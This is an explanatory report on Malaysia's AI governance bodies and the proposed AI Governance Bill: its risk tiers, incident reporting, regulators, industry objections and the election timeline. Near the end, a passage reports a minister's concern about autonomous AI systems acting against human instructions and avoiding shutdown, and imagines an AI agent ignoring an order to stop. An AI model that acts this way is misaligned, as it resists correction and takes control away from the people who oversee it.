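The government introduced the MY-AISafe institute at the July launch as a source of technical expertise. It would help regulators and other organisations evaluate and reduce AI risks, and work with government agencies, companies and universities. AI Malaysia lists the institute among its six functions as if it were already operating.

Later statements show that the institute was still being set up. In September, AI Malaysia said that establishing it was a priority. On 24 November, Gobind told Parliament that the government was developing it, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He said the institute would research, test and assess safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for the sectors that need them.

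None of these accounts names a director, gives a staff count or budget, or describes a test the institute has carried out. For now, MY-AISafe appears to be a planned unit with a broad remit.

Gobind also told Parliament that children may become emotionally dependent on AI companions and chatbots, a risk the institute could study. Testers might hold long conversations with a chatbot while posing as a lonely 13-year-old. They would record how often it discouraged the child from talking to family or friends, and whether it responded properly to signs of distress. They would then repeat the conversations in Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, because a chatbot that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages.

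MY-AISafe could test any product available to the public without a new law. It would need one to make a company provide its internal safety records, give testers access before release or fix the faults they find. Until then, the institute can publish its results, advise regulators and rely on companies to cooperate.

### MDEC, the industry promoter

The Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC) is older than any of the government's AI bodies. The government founded it in 1996 to run the Multimedia Super Corridor, a technology zone near Kuala Lumpur that offered companies tax breaks. A nationwide scheme called Malaysia Digital replaced the corridor programme in 2022.

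MDEC awards qualifying companies Malaysia Digital status, which can bring tax incentives and make it easier to hire foreign specialists. It also looks for investors, helps Malaysian companies sell abroad and runs training programmes. Two of these programmes, MyDigital Maker and Cikgu Juara Digital, introduce students and teachers to subjects such as robotics and data analytics, according to Newswav's *Nation targets regional AI leadership with 2026–2030 National Action Plan*.

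AI Malaysia coordinates policy across the government, while MDEC mostly deals with individual companies. A start-up that sells AI software to clinics, for example, would go to MDEC for Malaysia Digital status, investors and foreign customers. It would go to AI Malaysia for the ethics code and any healthcare project under the Action Plan, but neither body would license the software.

MDEC has some leverage over the start-up because it can withdraw the company's status if the company breaks the conditions. This only matters to companies that want the benefits, and it is a poor substitute for regulation. MDEC also has little reason to be strict with companies, since its main job is to attract them.

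The aims of MDEC and AI Malaysia have become more similar. *MDEC’s MDX Forum 2026 charts Malaysia’s next phase of AI growth* (The Star, September 2026), a promotional article about an MDEC event, described a shift from attracting investment in AI and digital infrastructure to making sure that this investment produces stronger local companies, better jobs and home-grown innovation. AI Malaysia wants much the same from the Action Plan, which calls for AI products "Made by Malaysia". The government will need to decide which body leads when both want to help the same company.

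MDEC has had four chief executives since the start of 2021. Surina Shukri was in charge at the time, and Mahadhir Aziz succeeded her later that year. Anuar Fariz Fadzil followed in October 2024 on a two-year contract. He decided not to seek a renewal and left on 2 October 2026, according to an MDEC announcement reported in Malaysiakini's *MDEC CEO Anuar Fariz Fadzil to conclude two-year tenure* (2026).

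MDEC credited Anuar with securing RM180 billion of digital investment. Its chairman, Ganesh Kumar Bangah, said Anuar had insisted on measuring the agency's work by real outcomes, such as good jobs and stronger Malaysian companies. The RM180 billion figure covers digital investment in general, not AI specifically, and doesn't measure either of those outcomes.

MDEC announced Marcellus's appointment on 27 November, eight weeks after Anuar left. His task is to speed up the growth of the digital economy and help make Malaysia an "AI Nation" by 2030, according to The Star's *MDEC appoints Adrian Marcellus as CEO* (2026). He knows the government's AI work well from when NAIO was at MyDIGITAL, which should make it easier for MDEC and AI Malaysia to divide the work.

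### Posts and powers in December 2026

MyDIGITAL Corporation still has a role in AI policy after NAIO's departure. According to MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2026* page, the corporation monitors the national digital economy plans for the ministry and is secretariat to the National Digital Economy and 4IR (fourth industrial revolution) Council, which the prime minister chairs. In August 2026, it launched a new version of Rakyat Digital, a website for digital skills and AI tools, at an AI Malaysia event, according to its *Majlis Pelancaran Rakyat Digital* (2026).

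Some of MyDIGITAL's work is similar to AI Malaysia's. In its *Request for Information (RFI)*, it looked for an outside partner to help coordinate and carry out a programme called "Towards an AI Nation". Yet its *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) described the new company as the country's "core execution entity" for AI.

| Post | Holder | Powers over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Anwar Ibrahim, since November 2022 | Can move AI between ministries; chairs Cabinet and the digital economy council |
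| Minister of Digital | Gobind Singh Deo, since December 2023 | Leads AI policy; can table the Bill; responsible for data protection law |
| Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation | Chang Lih Kang, since December 2022 | Funds research; responsible for AIGE, which is voluntary |
| AI Malaysia, chair | Aireen Omar, in post by September 2026 | Leads the board that oversees the company |
| AI Malaysia, chief executive | Arzumy Md Yusof, since 23 November 2026 | Coordinates the Action Plan and issues guidance; cannot license, inspect or fine |
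| MyDIGITAL Corporation, chief executive | Unclear after Adrian Marcellus's appointment to MDEC | Monitors digital plans and supports the council; no regulatory powers |
| MDEC, chair | Ganesh Kumar Bangah, in post in October 2026 | Leads the board that oversees the agency |
| MDEC, chief executive | Adrian Marcellus, appointed November 2026 | Promotes investment; can grant or withdraw Malaysia Digital status; does not regulate AI |

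## The proposed AI Governance Bill, 2025 to 2026

The Ministry of Digital has been working on an AI law since 2025, but by early December 2026 Gobind had not tabled one in Parliament. NAIO published its main proposals for public comment on 10 July 2026. They would give Malaysia its first AI law covering every sector, with a Central AI Authority to oversee it. Gobind expects to table the AI Governance Bill (the Bill) in early 2027.

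### How the date slipped

In July 2025 Gobind had not yet decided whether Malaysia needed an AI law. He was waiting for a report that NAIO had begun, after which the Cabinet would choose between legislation, regulations and "mere standards". He thought some areas would need legislation and hoped to have it in Parliament by the second half of 2026 (Ramlan, 2025, *Govt to table AI regulatory framework by second half next year*). Two months earlier, Chang had said he had no timetable for an AI law.

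By October the ministry was aiming to table the Bill in late 2026 and was forming a task force of agencies to oversee the drafting (The Star, *Digital Ministry targets tabling AI law late next year*, 2025). On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the Bill was almost ready (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025). The same day, he said he hoped by June 2026 to present the Cabinet with a framework, including the agencies needed to enforce the law (Bernama, *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026*, 2025).

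The Bill was still in the early drafting stage in February 2026, according to The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026), so "almost ready" was far too optimistic. MyDIGITAL then advertised for a consultant to help write the Bill. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP)* covered nearly the whole job, from finding gaps in existing laws to consulting regulators and preparing the draft, and required the consultant to bring in a law firm. Bids were due on 14 April, about 11 weeks before the end of June.

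*Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), a briefing for companies by the consultancy Access Partnership, listed a closed-door consultation with industry in June, submission to Cabinet around the end of July, formal drafting until October and a bill in Parliament in November or December. The public consultation ran from 10 to 31 July. AI Malaysia replaced NAIO three days before the consultation closed.

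In September Gobind said he would table the Bill that quarter or, at the latest, in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By 5 October he expected to table it in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Xinhua's report of his answers in Parliament on 24 November gives no later date.

### What NAIO proposed

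NAIO consulted on a description of the law before anyone had drafted its text, so the wording and much of the substance could still change. The law firms Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) have summarised the proposals in detail.

The law would cover an AI system if any one of three things is true:

- someone places it on the market or puts it into service in Malaysia
- someone designs, develops or uses it in Malaysia
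- a deployer established in Malaysia uses it, wherever the computers are.

The bill would apply to an AI system from early development until it is withdrawn. NAIO proposed two exemptions, one for individuals using AI for personal, family or household purposes and one for systems used solely for national defence or security. A police force or a welfare office would therefore not be exempt simply because it is part of the government.

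The duties would fall on developers and deployers. Developers materially shape what a system can do, and include companies that train a model, adapt it, build it into a larger product or modify it later. Deployers decide whether, where and how to use a system. One company can be both, and its responsibility would depend on how much control it has at each stage.

Both groups would have to give "due regard" to five principles:

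1. Human dignity: people keep meaningful control, and important decisions remain open to human review.
2. Transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the risk and the people affected.
3. Accountability: an identifiable person or organisation is always responsible, and nobody can shift the blame onto the AI.
4. Safety and security: developers and deployers look for risks and deal with them before harm occurs.
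5. Data governance: data is lawful, secure and good enough for its purpose.

Due regard means actively applying the principles in proportion to a system's possible effects. The list is shorter than the seven principles in MOSTI's voluntary guidelines, and it no longer includes fairness, the first of those seven, as a separate principle.

NAIO then sorted systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Test | Consequence |
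|---|---|---|
| 1: unacceptable risk | Someone develops or deploys the system intending to cause harm | Ban |
| 2: high risk | Nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3: low risk | No material harm is foreseeable | Due regard to the principles, good practice and lighter compliance |

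The proposed bill's definition of "harm" starts with four categories: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and breach of any written law. An assessment would consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

The test for tier 1 depends on a person's intent, so it is an awkward way to classify software. The same voice-cloning program would fall into tier 1 if a fraudster used it and probably into tier 3 if a film studio did.

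Developers and deployers would also have to report AI incidents, including failures, misuse, unexpected effects and near misses. The report would describe what happened, the foreseeable harm, the cause if known, and what the company did about it. Members of the public could complain directly to the Central AI Authority, which would keep a record of incidents to spot patterns.

The last major proposal is an AI sandbox, in which companies could test systems under supervision without meeting every legal requirement at once. The authority could run one central sandbox or use sector regulators' facilities. A sandbox would probably help small companies most, since few of them have compliance staff.

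### The Central AI Authority and the sector regulators

The authority would maintain the risk framework, supervise assessments, investigate incidents, order corrective action, and provide training and guidance. It could also compel companies to produce records, according to BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies. AI Malaysia has none of these investigative powers.

Existing regulators would continue to regulate their own sectors. The authority could appoint them as "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them if they have the legal authority, expertise and capacity. Sectoral leads would turn the national principles into guidelines or codes of practice for their sectors. *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*, an article by the Indian cybersecurity organisation CyberPeace, suggests the central bank for finance and the Securities Commission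 for capital markets. NAIO wanted the central body to give the most help in sectors with weaker regulators. Access Partnership warned that different leads might impose inconsistent rules.

It is still unclear who would be the Central AI Authority. There are at least three possibilities:

- AI Malaysia. The Bill could give the company statutory powers, and it already has a board, a chief executive and some of the right functions. But it also promotes AI adoption, so it might have to investigate projects that it had helped to start.
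- A new statutory body. This would separate regulation from promotion, but the government would have to find more money and more specialists, and it would take longer to set up.
- The proposed Data Commission. In February 2026 Gobind said the ministry was planning an independent regulator to protect national data sovereignty, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026). The government was still studying the idea in August.

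The Data Commission seems the least likely of the three. An AI regulator would deal with data, but it would also have to work out why a medical system missed a tumour or a chatbot encouraged a child to harm herself. In October 2026 Gobind described AI Malaysia as the source of expertise for measuring the effectiveness and risks of AI, and his own ministry as leading and coordinating the other ministries (Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). That fits the first option, but he did not say that AI Malaysia would enforce the law.

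### A hiring tool under the proposals

Suppose an electronics manufacturer in Penang uses an American company's software to rank job applicants, and the software runs on servers in Ireland. The law would cover this use because the manufacturer is established in Malaysia and uses the tool there. The American company would be a developer and the manufacturer a deployer. If the manufacturer retrained the tool on records of its own staff, it would probably become a developer as well.

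Nobody intends harm, so the tool would not be in tier 1. According to Access Partnership, NAIO had employment in mind for the high-risk tier, along with clinical care, welfare decisions and critical infrastructure. The manufacturer would therefore have to assess the risks, keep records, monitor the results and have a person review important decisions. A rejected applicant should be able to get some explanation.

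The list of harms fits this case badly. A biased ranking does not kill or injure anyone, and it may not break any written law, because Malaysian law gives job applicants little protection against bias by private employers. The four categories are a baseline, and Parliament or the authority could add unfair treatment. If neither does, the manufacturer could argue that the tool belongs in tier 3.

If the manufacturer then discovered that the tool marks down women who have taken a career break, it would report an incident, even if its recruiters had caught the problem before rejecting anyone. The authority could investigate and direct the manufacturer to stop using the tool until it was fixed.

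The authority would find it much harder to make the American company hand over test results if the company has no office or assets in Malaysia. In practice, the authority would have leverage over the customer instead. A bank using the same software might also have to deal with the central bank as the lead regulator for its sector, but recruitment in general has no equivalent regulator.

### What ministers want from the law

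In February 2026 Anwar said the Bill would give special attention to citizens' rights and to moral and ethical questions. He contrasted this with Western practice, which he thought concentrated on technical and legal matters. Five months later NAIO put human dignity first among its principles, but its four categories of harm are almost entirely legal.

Anwar also wanted to make sure developers who train AI on copyrighted text, images, audio and video do not infringe creators' rights. The deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, said the Bill would help through risk assessments, transparency rules and audits, but would not replace the Copyright Act (The Sun Daily's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* (2026)). Under the July proposals, infringement would presumably count as a harm because it breaches a written law.

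Gobind has mentioned deepfakes more often than any other problem. In June he called the Bill a preventive layer on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law* (2026) reported that the government would prosecute offenders under those existing laws and use the new law to manage the risks. A separate Cyber Crime Bill is to cover malicious deepfakes and digital identity theft.

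His position on content has shifted, or at least become more precise. In February he said the country needed a legal framework to regulate AI-generated content. By 24 June he said the government did not intend to regulate AI output directly and would concentrate on preventing risks (Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026)). This is consistent with the exemption for personal use, which might cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. In that case, the AI law would apply to the company that supplied the app, and the police would have to use other laws against the teenager.

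The ministry has made more specific promises about children. Companies that make chatbots or apps "aimed at children" would have to design them to be safe from the outset, check their risks regularly and screen out harmful material, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In November Gobind said that the government was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for high-risk uses. It would coordinate with the Health Ministry on mental health and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry on social protection. Many children use general chatbots designed for adults, which a rule limited to products "aimed at" children would not cover.

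On 28 October Gobind told Parliament that the government recognised the risk of autonomous AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown. He cited reports by Anthropic, the American AI company, and said the risk required stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty.

NAIO's proposals would cover this problem mainly through human oversight and incident reporting. A company whose AI agent ignored an order to stop would probably have to report an "unexpected effect", even if staff shut it down before it did any damage. But the system would not automatically fall into the banned tier, because no person intended harm. The authority probably could not judge such an incident without help from the foreign developer, which would know far more about how it had trained the model.

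### Objections from business, lawyers and civil society

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, submitted the most detailed published criticism from industry. It supports a risk-based law but wants much narrower definitions. It argued that counting a breach of "any written law" as harm could treat rules on buying office supplies the same as rules that prevent injury. It wants to delete or substantially narrow that category. It also wants to drop the banned tier, because the Penal Code already covers people who intend harm.

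The first criticism is sound, but deleting the category would also remove the clearest way for the risk framework to cover copyright and data protection. BSA suggests instead treating a system as high-risk if it decides who gets a job, credit, housing, education, healthcare or insurance. This works better for the hiring tool than NAIO's list, because the Penang manufacturer could not then argue that biased hiring falls outside the law.

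BSA also objected that the reporting rules seem to apply to every tier and set no thresholds or deadlines, and that companies already report data breaches and cyber incidents to other authorities. NAIO proposed to address this duplication by integrating the new system with existing sector channels, and Gobind repeated the proposal in November. He has also said that he does not want laws that limit innovation, but that does not settle which faults companies must report or how quickly.

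According to CyberPeace, law firms have instead asked for harsher penalties and clearer thresholds. One of them, Edwin Lee & Partners, said the government would need a mechanism for international cooperation to enforce the law against foreign developers. Ministers do not appear to have answered that point. The bill's wide territorial scope would cover foreign companies, but Malaysia has far less economic leverage to make them comply than the European Union does.

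CyberPeace's comparison with the EU AI Act is also relevant to the complaint about vague terms. The EU names specific prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and requires formal assessments before some systems reach the market. NAIO relied on principles and a list of harms, and left the details to later guidelines and sectoral leads. This would let regulators adapt as AI changes, but companies and the public cannot judge the law properly until they see those details. BSA wants consultation on the draft text before it is tabled and on the binding rules that follow, and at least 12 to 18 months to comply after the rules are published.

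Doctors want to know who pays when AI contributes to an injury. The Medical Protection Society, which supports over 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, said the proposals do not cover legal liability (Medical Protection Society's *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed*). It fears that a doctor who relied on a defective system could bear all the blame.

In January, Wilson told Parliament that the Bill would create a statutory duty of care for developers and deployers, according to Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026). NAIO's phrase in July, "due regard", sounds weaker. Wilson also said that existing laws would deal with any negative impacts. This is a partial answer, but it does not change the doctor's position.

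Before NAIO published anything, civil society groups had asked who would be consulted. Sinar Project (2025), a Malaysian open government and digital rights group, called for equal representation in public consultations and tied this to Malaysia's commitments on women's rights. Wilson answered a similar concern in Parliament by saying that NAIO's working groups included 170 experts, some of them from civil society.

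Those groups may have helped, but three weeks is a short consultation for a law that would affect every sector. Large companies and their advisers could respond in that time, especially those that had taken part in the closed-door meetings in June. A small disability or migrant workers' group would have had to find out about the proposals, understand them and write a response by 31 July. A second consultation on the draft text would partly fix this, but it would delay the bill further.

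### The election deadline

Anwar expects a general election around August 2027, and the country must hold one by February 2028. Bills that have not passed lapse when Parliament dissolves for the election. If Gobind tables the Bill in March 2027 and Anwar holds the election in August, both houses would have perhaps three or four months to pass it. That is feasible for a government with a majority, but another six-month delay could leave the Bill to the next Parliament.

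Even if Parliament passed the Bill before the election, its main duties would not take effect until afterwards. In November 2025 Gobind presented the drafting committee as part of the government's preparations against deepfakes and manipulated information before the election. If Parliament passed the Bill in June 2027 and companies got the 12 months that BSA wants, the main duties would begin in mid-2028, after the last possible election date. During the campaign, the government would have to rely on the Communications and Multimedia Act and other existing laws.
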